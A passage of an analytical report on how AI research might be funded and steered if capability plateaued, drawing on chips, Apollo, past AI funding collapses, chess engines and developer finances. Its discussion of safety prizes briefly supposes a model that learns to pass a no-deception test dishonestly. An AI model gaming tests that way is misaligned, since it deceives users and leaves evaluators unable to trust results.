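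Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the first stage of training takes months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run alone probably lasted 90 to 165 days. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

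A minimum time for developing each generation of AI would not make progress fade. If every generation improves on the last by the same percentage, Ord's model gives steady exponential growth, possibly much faster than today's, until some other limit takes over. If every generation adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear and the percentage gains shrink. Stopping the research would bring no benefit in either case.

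Adding researchers shortens the work only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with λ in the growth equation. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers working at once make progress only about 126 times as fast. Making each researcher think faster avoids some duplicated work but does not make experiments finish sooner.

Some research also has to happen in order. If a project consists of ten week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes ten weeks however many researchers are available. A lab with spare chips could shorten this by running every possible follow-up in advance. If each experiment had two possible results, the lab could finish in one week by running 1,023 experiments at once, but it would have to foresee every possible result and use about a hundred times as much compute.

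## What happened to research effort when other technologies slowed or passed human level?

In chips, farming and medicine, research effort kept growing for decades as progress got more expensive, mainly because people bought the improved products. The US government began cutting its space budget years before the first Moon landing, and it cut funding for AI research when projects disappointed. Research on computer chess has continued for almost thirty years since a machine beat the world champion, and volunteers have done most of it.

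### Fields that spent more as returns fell

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that chip progress takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper measures research effort as the number of researchers a field's research spending could hire at the pay of highly educated workers. It then divides the field's growth rate by that number to get research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

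Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper reports a similar pattern for crops and medicines:

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | Steady growth of 35% a year |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 times | Yield growth fell by more than half |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23 times | Yield growth rose by about a quarter |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 times | Yield growth fell by about half |
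| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 times | Little trend in yearly approvals |
| Cancer trials | 1975–2006 | 14 times | Years of life saved peaked around 1990 |

Chip makers and drug companies paid for their own research, while companies and the government shared the cost of crop research. The size of each increase depends on which spending is counted. For chips, the estimated increase ranges from 8 to 26 times. For corn, the estimate drops from 23 times to about 5 times if research on pesticides and herbicides is included.

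Cancer researchers ran a growing number of trials after the gains in years of life had begun to shrink, presumably because even a small improvement in treatment is worth a lot to patients. The years of life saved by falling cancer mortality were about 40 percent lower in the 2000s than at their peak around 1990. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

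In a comment on the chip figures, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady percentage growth may be the wrong standard for judging research. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first. Customers were paying for those transistors, so it is less surprising that companies hired 18 times as many researchers to keep percentage growth constant.

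These cases probably make persistence look more common than it is, because each field has good records of spending and results over several decades, and a technology that its backers abandoned would not have such records. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85 percent of a broad sample of companies, but the sample included only companies that kept doing research.

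Research effort in the table also grew slowly, by about 4 to 9 percent a year, while the inputs to AI research have recently tripled each year. At that pace, an 18-fold increase, which took 43 years for chips, takes less than three. The history suggests that funders will accept falling returns for a very long time, but it includes no case in which they did so while their costs tripled every year.

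### Apollo

The United States paid for the Apollo programme to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The government spent the equivalent of $338 billion on its lunar programme over 13 years.

NASA's budget began to fall well before it met its goal of landing people on the Moon. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked at over $67 billion in 1964 and 1965 and had fallen to about $41 billion by the first landing in 1969, according to Space Insider's *NASA's Budget Over Time*. Some decline was natural, since NASA had by then developed much of what it needed. But the space programme also had to compete for money with President Johnson's social programmes and the war in Vietnam. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a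 history of the Apollo missions, Apollo itself suffered little, but NASA had to postpone the programmes meant to follow it.

Astronauts landed on the Moon six times, the last in December 1972. As of March 2026, Apollo was still the only programme that had put people there (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Dreier puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projected spending on Artemis, the current programme to return people to the Moon, at roughly $105 billion.

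After Apollo, NASA's budget levelled off in the 1970s and the agency moved on to the space shuttle. Its share of federal spending, at times over 4 percent in the 1960s, was about 0.35 percent in 2025, according to The Planetary Society, though the share exaggerates the fall in funding because the federal budget has grown. The government kept paying for space research but had little interest in paying for better ways to do what it had already done.

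### The AI funding collapses

From the 1960s to the 1990s, American AI research also depended on a single government sponsor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided most of the funding, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1971 DARPA began a programme to make computers understand continuous speech. It committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more. Advisers recommended a target vocabulary of 1,000 words.

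HARPY, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

Speech recognition research continued without DARPA. IBM and other companies kept investing, and DARPA returned to the field in 1984. In 1997 Dragon Systems, founded by two researchers from the Carnegie Mellon project, released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had left because of a disputed test, although the technology could still improve a lot. The backers of a human-level AI system could make the same mistake if they had no agreed way to measure further progress.

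*There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that any slowdown in AI research from 1974 to 1980 mainly affected a few elite laboratories. Histories often describe those years as the first "AI winter", a general collapse in funding and interest. Congress had restricted the military to research with direct military uses, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill had led to cuts in Britain. But membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Spending could still have fallen while membership grew. However, the National Research Council found that DARPA's funding of the leading university laboratories did not fall much, although the agency demanded more practical results.

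The boom and bust of the 1980s were larger. After Japan announced an ambitious computing project, American researchers used the fear of falling behind to campaign for public money. DARPA launched a programme in 1983 that was supposed to cost $1 billion over ten years. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Companies were investing around $1 billion a year by 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

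Much of the private money went into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Few companies could afford that, and the market collapsed. DARPA had already dropped its main project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards fast numerical calculation.

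Senator adds that expert systems often did only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because they spend most of their time on other tasks. Amdahl's law describes this problem, which would not apply to an AI that could do the whole job.

Relational databases reached the market at about the same time, also through start-ups with close links to universities. The databases thrived because companies could use them for almost any kind of record. Oracle, the best-known database company, later built rule processing from expert systems into its products.

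AI research continued after the boom. Some researchers called their work by other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and their work on neural networks led to today's models. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Counts of the term "artificial intelligence" in books had fallen by more than two-thirds from their peak by 2010, but they overstate the decline in research because researchers had renamed so much of the work.

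### Chess and go after human level

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the company retired the machine soon afterwards. Volunteers have since made chess programs much stronger. The strongest is Stockfish, a free program whose contributors donate code and computer time. It can beat any human even on old or cheap hardware.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of *d* points should score

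1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, version 18 gained up to 46 more, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to another 44. A lead of 44 points is worth an average score of 56 percent. If the three gains simply add up, version 19 would score about 69 percent against version 16. The developers report the largest gains they measured, so the improvement under other conditions may be smaller.

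Progress has continued despite predictions that it was about to end. In December 2025, a tester of chess programs predicted in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* that Stockfish's progress would stall once its developers had finished tuning a new kind of neural network (Uski and Pohl, 2025). Version 18 included that network, and version 19 improved on version 18 by almost as much as version 18 had improved on its predecessor.

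The research also makes chess programs faster. Version 17 can analyse a game at least six times as fast as version 14 with about the same quality. People who study chess with a computer may value the speed more than extra strength, which they could hardly notice.

Work on Go also continued after a program beat a top human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and the company retired it from competition a year later. Volunteers used DeepMind's published methods to build open programs such as Leela Zero. DeepMind moved on to other problems, including chess, where its next system, AlphaZero, beat the chess program Stockfish in a match. By version 11, Stockfish was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost.

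Nobody has estimated total research effort in computer chess as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, so it is unclear whether effort rose or fell after 1997. Volunteers contribute substantially, and the system that tests changes to Stockfish can use tens of thousands of processor cores at once. But this computing power costs far less than frontier AI research, and donors can supply it without expecting to make money.

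### Does AI research have what kept other research going?

Customers kept paying for better chips, seeds and drugs. Early AI depended on a handful of sponsors, partly because it had few products to sell, according to Communications of the ACM. AI companies now have a large market, but demand for human-level AI would not guarantee demand for anything better.

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a future in which models remain slightly less intelligent than an ordinary smart person. These models can do most jobs well, so companies that sell AI workers are under less pressure to make them smarter. Several companies still spend huge sums trying to do so because some of the most valuable jobs, including AI research, require more intelligence. The scenario is fiction, but its economic reasoning is plausible, since a few very valuable uses could support research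 that most customers did not need.

The US government quickly spent a lot of money because it feared the Soviet Union and Japan, but neither rivalry sustained that spending for long. Competition among chip makers lasted much longer, because a company that stopped improving its chips would lose customers to the others. The volunteers who work on chess programs also have close competition. In a July 2026 list from the rating group CCRL, Stockfish 18 was only six rating points ahead of a program called Reckless. AI developers compete for customers as chip makers do, and national rivalry adds to the pressure. If progress became very slow, however, a company could stop its research without falling far behind.

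Apollo and Deep Blue each had a goal that everyone could recognise when it was met. Human-level AI could become a similar goal, and its backers might lose interest once they reached it. Because the term is so vaguely defined, they might also declare success early. But making AI cheaper or more reliable has no obvious end point, so that work is more like chip development than Apollo.

One person can now build a chess program that is stronger than any human. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes doing so in about a week, with Anthropic's Claude writing the code. Frontier AI research is much more expensive. A single training run can cost over $100 million, so volunteers could not replace a frontier developer that gave up.

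Small groups could still improve smaller models, and could work on a wider range of models as costs fell. But progress is also easier to measure in chess, where anyone can test an improvement by playing enough games. Small groups would find it easiest to work on AI abilities that are just as easy to test, such as programming and mathematics.

AI research therefore has the market and competition that sustained chip research, but also the high costs that made early AI dependent on a few sponsors. The chip industry would be the better precedent if improvements in AI kept selling. Otherwise, the best precedent might be the 1980s, when the field lost most of its funding and a smaller group of researchers kept working.

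### When the product does the research

The main objection to these comparisons is that none of the products could do the research that improved them. A better variety of corn cannot breed the next one. Faster computers help engineers design chips, but chip makers still had to hire 18 times as many people. Human-level AI could do its own research, so its history might be very different.

From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that AI is less unusual than it seems. Almost every science has produced tools that speed up its own research, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, and many have also produced profitable products that can fund more research, but every field has run into diminishing returns. The essay concludes that the chance of near-infinite self-improvement is far below 0.01 percent.

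The historical record can't support such a small number, because no earlier field had a product that could replace all of its researchers. The essay also says that AI is nowhere near directing its own research, which is out of date now that agents can design and run experiments. But the essay is right that even very useful tools have not prevented ideas from getting harder to find.

Computer chess comes closest to a field in which the product does the research. Chess programs play the games that test each change to Stockfish, and a separate program, Leela Chess Zero, evaluates the positions used to train Stockfish. Language models have also begun to suggest changes. In a 2025 forum discussion, *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* (Matovic, Triller and syzygy), the programmer Jost Triller describes using a language model to generate roughly 500 changes to Stockfish. A few passed a short test,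 and one later passed a longer test of 321,012 games.

A success rate this low would make the process impractical if each test required a large training run, but testing a change to a chess program takes much less compute. Triller still had to write the scripts that ran the process and submit the successful changes by hand. The experiment shows that machines helped improve a program that was already far beyond human level, but not that they could keep the project going on their own.

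The objection is strong for research progress. If the returns to research were high enough, AI progress could accelerate in a way that chip progress never did, and the pattern of rising effort and steady results would not apply.

This objection is weaker when applied to research effort, because people would still decide whether to pay for the research. Chip makers could expand their research only by spending much more, but an automated lab could run more machine researchers on the same chips whenever its software became more efficient. Effort could therefore grow on a flat budget, so the lab's backers might tolerate lower returns than chip makers did.

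Automation would also remove many of the people who keep research going when funding stops. When sponsors left AI research, many of the people trained in it stayed, and some renamed their work to find new funding. Chess programmers continue without pay because they enjoy it. An automated lab would have few such people, and its owner could move all of its machine researchers to other work almost at once.

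## Who would pay for the research?

If AI stopped improving at human level, its customers could pay for a large research effort, because human-level AI would probably earn far more than today's models do. Most of that funding would go into making AI cheaper and more reliable. The money investors have staked on much stronger models would be most at risk. Governments would be the most likely to fund military AI and safety research.

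### Who pays now

Technology companies that build data centres spend the most. According to figures Fortune published in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. By Bloomberg's count, these four companies and Oracle have also promised more than $3 trillion of future spending (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026).

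IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet has promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has promised over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not started and that run for up to 30 years. Some of the money is not for AI, since the count includes consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Most of the AI spending is not for research itself, though researchers can use the same chips that serve customers.

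These companies are spending faster than they earn. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies. Oracle's turned negative earlier. Oracle expects to recover by 2028 and wants suppliers and customers to fund more of each project upfront. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

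Anthropic already earns enough to cover its research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, goes through the accounts the company filed before it sold shares to the public. Quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About nine-tenths of that was an accounting effect, because investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the notes gained value as the company did.

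OpenAI sells less and loses much more:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 45% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11% | −109% |

The comparison is rough because the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). That figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

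Investors make up the difference. Anthropic's public share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

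Investors became warier of AI while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. By December 4 it was slightly lower. Chip companies' shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Even so, Stan reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on their first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows.

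A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money, but doesn't reduce the cash it already has. OpenAI is therefore more exposed than Anthropic. The first $11 billion of OpenAI's new funding is about equal to its operating loss in the third quarter, although that loss is not the same as cash spent.

### What would survive if investors stopped expecting superintelligence?

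Developers earn revenue from existing products. Investors supply money because of what they expect later, but not all of them are betting on superintelligence. Some may be betting only that more businesses will use AI, or that it will reach human level. Those bets could still pay off if progress stopped around human level.

Nobody publishes a breakdown of investors' motives, but the accounts show how much each company depends on investors. OpenAI's revenue covered about 43 percent of its costs, including pay in shares, in the third quarter. In 2025 it covered 38 percent, based on Cape Fear Advisors' figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

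OpenAI probably couldn't eliminate its losses by stopping research. If it spreads its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 evenly over the year, and 56 percent still goes to training and experiments as in 2025, research compute will cost about $7 billion a quarter. That is less than the third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion. Without new investment, OpenAI would also have to cut other costs, raise prices or sell much more.

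At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised from investors. But in September, a draft of its filing listed $518 billion of compute commitments, most of which it could not cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). By late October the commitments totaled about $800 billion, or 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for this only if it keeps growing quickly, but it has warned investors that growth will slow, possibly by a lot.

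These commitments could protect research for a while. If demand grew more slowly than a developer had planned, it would have spare chips that it still had to pay for, and it might as well let researchers use them. Researchers could therefore have more compute in the first years of a plateau than they had before it. The protection would end when the contracts ran out or the chips needed replacing, and much sooner if the developer went bankrupt.

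*But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that another collapse in AI funding is unlikely because AI companies now earn money from customers, whereas the earlier collapses came when public sponsors lost patience. The page cites a projection that OpenAI would bring in $12.7 billion in 2025, which the company slightly exceeded. But OpenAI also spent $21 billion more than it earned that year, so it still needed patient backers. Private investors can lose patience too, as they did with expert systems in the 1980s.

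In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and doubts that progress on problems with checkable answers will lead to one. If enough investors came to agree, developers' shares could lose much of their value before the developers lost any customers. A developer that covered its costs could continue its research, but one that relied on selling new shares might have to shrink quickly.

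The market for human-level AI would be much larger than today's, though. Wages make up roughly half of the world's yearly output of about $120 trillion. If companies that sell AI took in 5 percent of those wages, or $3 trillion, and spent a tenth of that on research, their research budget would be $300 billion a year. That is nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at the third-quarter rate. Both percentages are invented, and competition could push them down, but customers could clearly support more research than they do now. Whether companies would fund it depends on what each project earns them.

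### A company's choice

Consider an invented company that spends $20 billion a year on running its models for customers. A research project would cut this bill by 10 percent and change nothing else. The saving is $2 billion a year, but rivals need only four months to find or copy the same improvement. After that, competition forces everyone to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. The company keeps the benefit for a third of a year, so the project is worth

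$20 billion × 10% × 4/12 ≈ $0.67 billion

Now suppose ideas have become harder to find and the same project saves only 1 percent, which makes it worth $67 million. As returns diminish, the value of each project falls in proportion, and the company stops funding research when a project would cost more than it brings in.

Machine researchers reduce the cost. Suppose that the project needs 200 researchers for a year and $200 million of compute for experiments. Skilled AI researchers now routinely earn over $1 million a year, according to If Anyone Builds It, so the human team costs about $200 million. A machine researcher might cost $300 a day, based on the earlier rough estimate for OpenAI's agents, so 200 of them would cost $15 million over 250 working days.

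| | Human researchers | Machine researchers | Machine researchers, a quarter of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $200 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Compute for experiments | $200 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Total | $400 million | $215 million | $65 million |
| Smallest saving that repays the cost | 6% | 3.2% | 1% |

Automating the labour makes some smaller improvements worth pursuing, but the 1 percent project still loses money because the experiments cost as much as before. It breaks even only if machines can also get the same result from a quarter of the experiments. Cheap machine researchers would therefore keep far more projects worth funding if they were good at designing experiments, or if they worked on problems that needed few experiments.

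Company size also matters. With a yearly bill of $200 billion instead of $20 billion, the same 1 percent saving would be worth $670 million, enough to cover the cost of even the human team. Small percentage gains are worth more as AI use grows, which helps explain why chip makers kept paying for research as it became more expensive.

Human-level AI might also make chips more expensive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that a common Nvidia chip, which rents for around $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers as capable as GPT-5. If each could do work worth $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 of work an hour, and companies would bid up the rent. Todd reported in spring 2026 that chip rents had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling by about 30 percent a year.

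Higher chip rents would not necessarily discourage research into efficiency. If chips cost ten times as much, the experiments in the example and running the models for customers would both cost ten times as much, so the saving would also be ten times as large. Research that saved no compute, such as a speculative search for a new kind of AI, would be harder to fund, because it would have to compete for chips with customers who would pay for work immediately.

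### Rivals and imitators

The four-month lead in the example is close to what developers face now. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. At a plateau the gap might disappear, because open models could catch up once closed models stopped improving.

Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models. Todd thinks AI already usually sells for less than it is worth to customers, because open models compete fiercely. A plateau could therefore bring enormous use of AI but little profit for the companies that develop it. This is the main reason to doubt that a large market would guarantee a large research budget.

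Innovators in other industries also keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations in the second half of the 20th century. The worked example gives a similar figure. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent saving of $2 billion a year is worth $40 billion, and the company keeps $0.67 billion of it, or 1.7 percent, which is still enough to pay for the project.

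A lead could last longer than four months for some kinds of research. Imitators can train their own models on a closed model's answers, but they can't see the software that runs it. If a company kept a cost-saving method secret for a full year, the 1 percent project would be worth $200 million, three times as much as with a four-month lead. Automation might make secrets easier to keep, because fewer researchers would take their knowledge to other companies.

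Rivalry also makes stopping risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Such a company may pay for a project that earns nothing, because a rival that finished first could take its customers. In the example, being four months behind on a 10 percent saving would cost the company about as much as a four-month lead would earn it.

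Competitive pressure to fund research is strong when a few months of work can produce a clearly better model. It would weaken at a plateau, where a company could skip a year of research, fall only a few percent behind, and buy or copy what it had missed. If every company reasoned this way, research would slow down even though everyone would benefit from more of it.

Companies that own chips have another reason to pay for the research. If AI work is scarce and a new method gets 10 percent more of it out of every chip, a company with a quarter of the world's chips gains a quarter of the extra work, even if everyone else uses the method from the first day. Some of the gain would go to customers as the extra supply lowered prices. But the company would benefit without having a lead over its competitors, so a few large chip owners might find it worth paying for shared or openly published research.

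### How AI could pay for its own growth

More capable AI can also fund its own improvement. It raises output, the extra output pays for more compute, and the compute helps to produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, in which output can mean an economy's GDP or a company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within companies.

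Suppose investors fund a 10 percent increase in a developer's compute. Its models improve enough to raise revenue by 6 percent, which pays for 6 percent more compute. That raises revenue by another 3.6 percent, and so on. The total increase in compute eventually reaches 25 percent, since 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25, and growth then stops until someone adds more money. If 10 percent more compute raised revenue by more than 10 percent, growth would continue without new investors.

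Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of three loops together. In the first, AI improves its own algorithms. In the second, revenue pays for training compute and data, and in the third, revenue pays for the compute that researchers use. Acceleration sustains itself if the sum is above 1, even if each loop is too weak on its own. The first loop has a strength of about 0.56 by the estimate discussed earlier, so the two economic loops would together have to supply more than 0.44. They would work more slowly, because data centres and chip factories take years to build.

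Revenue figures suggest that the loop is strong but has not kept speeding up. By Todd's count, the revenue of frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was about 46 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second, an annual rate of about 4.6-fold. Investors and customers both contributed to this growth, so we can't tell from these figures how much would have happened without new investment.

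All three loops depend on models getting better. If capability hit a hard ceiling, more compute and better algorithms would no longer improve the models, and all three loops would weaken.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe a feedback loop that could continue without superintelligence. In their model, AI systems are workers that produce goods and do research, and the economy reinvests part of the output in chips to run more of them. The loop doesn't need smarter models because adding workers of the same ability still increases output. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

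They calculate that this would happen if AI did only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector of the economy. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. The effect of automation varies by field because some fields have suffered less from diminishing returns. Automating a task in chip research would contribute about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

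Human-level AI could do far more than 13 percent of the tasks in most sectors. Taken literally, the model would therefore predict that the economy would grow explosively without superintelligence, and that the budget for compute would grow just as fast. The limit that Cunningham and colleagues call running out of GDP would move further away every year.

However, the 13 percent figure depends on the generous assumption that there are no bottlenecks, so abundant automated work can make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. In practice, a construction company with unlimited free architects would still need builders. Davidson and colleagues think that such bottlenecks are important and would make growth trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough. Even above the threshold, growth might take many decades to become explosive. In their example of a fast case, which also ignores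 bottlenecks, it takes six years.

At a plateau, the bottlenecks would mostly be in physical work, so research on robots and chip factories would be profitable. The economic loop could then fund a growing research effort, but investors would have no special reason to spend the money on better AI models.

### Public money

Governments pay for some research that companies neglect because the companies would get too little of the benefit. Governments also pay for military research to be ahead of an enemy.

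A military advantage depends on how two sides compare, so small gains can matter a lot. If two countries had equally capable AI, a method that found software flaws slightly faster could let one of them break into the other's systems first. Each would have reason to keep working on such methods as long as it feared the other was doing so. Armed forces also keep their results secret, so a lead could last longer than in a commercial market. But fear of a rival can fade, as it did after the United States won the race to the Moon.

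Military spending on frontier AI has been small compared with private spending. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about what OpenAI lost every week in the third quarter of 2026.

The department could afford much more. One percent of a defence budget of $1 trillion, roughly the current American level, is $10 billion a year. That would not replace OpenAI's investors, who cover more than this amount every quarter. But if half of it paid for machine researchers at $300 a day and half for experiments, it would buy about 67,000 researcher-years of work annually, many times the research staff of any frontier developer. Military funding could therefore support a large automated programme even after private investors left, but not several companies with large staffs and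 millions of customers to serve.

Public computing programmes could also keep open research going if companies lost interest. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, and an American pilot programme has given university researchers access to AI computing since 2024. Even several times the European sum would be small next to the trillion dollars that Alphabet alone has promised to spend. Governments would also have to replace the chips every few years, so each programme would need repeated political support.

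Safety research has a stronger claim on public money. A company that makes its AI safer protects many people it can't charge, because they aren't its customers. Competition may also discourage a company from slowing down to do the work. Safety research would lose some urgency if AI plateaued and stopped gaining dangerous abilities, but billions of copies of human-level systems would still be a serious danger if they were unreliable or easy to misuse.

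Grants pay for research in advance and suit problems where nobody knows what a solution would look like. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Automation would let such a fund pay for far more work. At $300 a day, $15 million would buy 50,000 days of work from automated researchers, though experiments would cost extra and someone would have to judge the results.

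The sponsor of a prize pays only for success. In 2004 the $10 million Ansari X Prize went to the first private team to fly a crewed craft into space twice within two weeks, and the competing teams together reportedly spent over $100 million. A prize can therefore attract more research spending than the sponsor contributes, but the sponsor has to define success precisely, which is difficult in AI safety. For example, a prize for a model that never deceived its users would need a test that the model could not learn to pass dishonestly.

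Purchase commitments create a market where customers are too poor to support one. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among children in poor countries. Companies that developed a suitable vaccine would receive a higher price for their first doses if they agreed to sell later ones cheaply. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified.

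Governments could use the same method for AI. They might promise to buy medicines for neglected diseases from whoever developed them with AI, which would pay for both specialised models and laboratory robots. They could also commit to buying any AI system that reached a very low error rate in hospitals or courts. Such a commitment costs nothing if the research fails, so it would suit a government that doubted whether further progress was possible.

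### What each payer would keep and drop

During a plateau, each funder would judge research by its own aims. The table covers the case where most experts expect general capability to rise slowly, if at all, for at least ten years.

| Payer | Would probably keep | Would probably drop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, through developers' revenue | Lower running costs, fewer errors, models for particular jobs | Larger training runs that barely improve the product |
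| Owners of data centres | Chip design and software that gets more work out of each chip | New sites meant mainly for training |
| Investors | Robotics and companies that put existing AI to work | Developers whose value depends on superintelligence |
| Armed forces | Cyber operations, autonomous weapons, models that work without a network | General research that companies would do anyway |
| Civil agencies and charities | Safety, neglected diseases, university research | Subsidies for companies to catch up with leading models |

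Some developers would have more freedom than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and that its founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside shareholders could not easily force it to abandon safety research or a search for stronger AI that the founders believed in. But the founders could not force anyone to buy new shares, so the company would have to pay for the work from its savings and profits.

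The search for a way past the plateau would be hardest to fund, because it would bring in nothing until it succeeded. It could still be a reasonable bet. If a company thinks a $2 billion yearly programme has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a breakthrough worth $1 trillion to it, the expected gain is $5 billion a year, more than twice the cost. If ten years of failure lowered the estimated chance to 0.1 percent, the expected gain would fall to $1 billion a year, less than the programme costs.

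The company might then shrink the programme instead of ending it. A human research team is hard to reassemble once it breaks up, but machine researchers are software, so the company can store them with all their records. It could spend $20 million a year, a hundredth of the original budget, and expand the programme within days if a result looked promising and chips were available.

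## Who would decide what the machines work on?

Executives at frontier developers now set the aims of AI research and divide the compute, while AI agents choose a growing share of the experiments. Machines will probably take over choosing experiments first, because the results soon show whether a choice was good. Aims can't be tested this way, and under the developers' published rules, people still set them. In a fully automated lab, though, those people might be a few executives, with hardly any staff left who could refuse to carry out their plans.

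### Aims, compute and experiments

Funders can steer research by paying for some kinds and not others, but somebody at the lab still has to decide how to use the money. Deciding what to work on involves setting the aims of the research (such as a cheaper or safer model), dividing the chips among projects, and choosing each project's next experiment.

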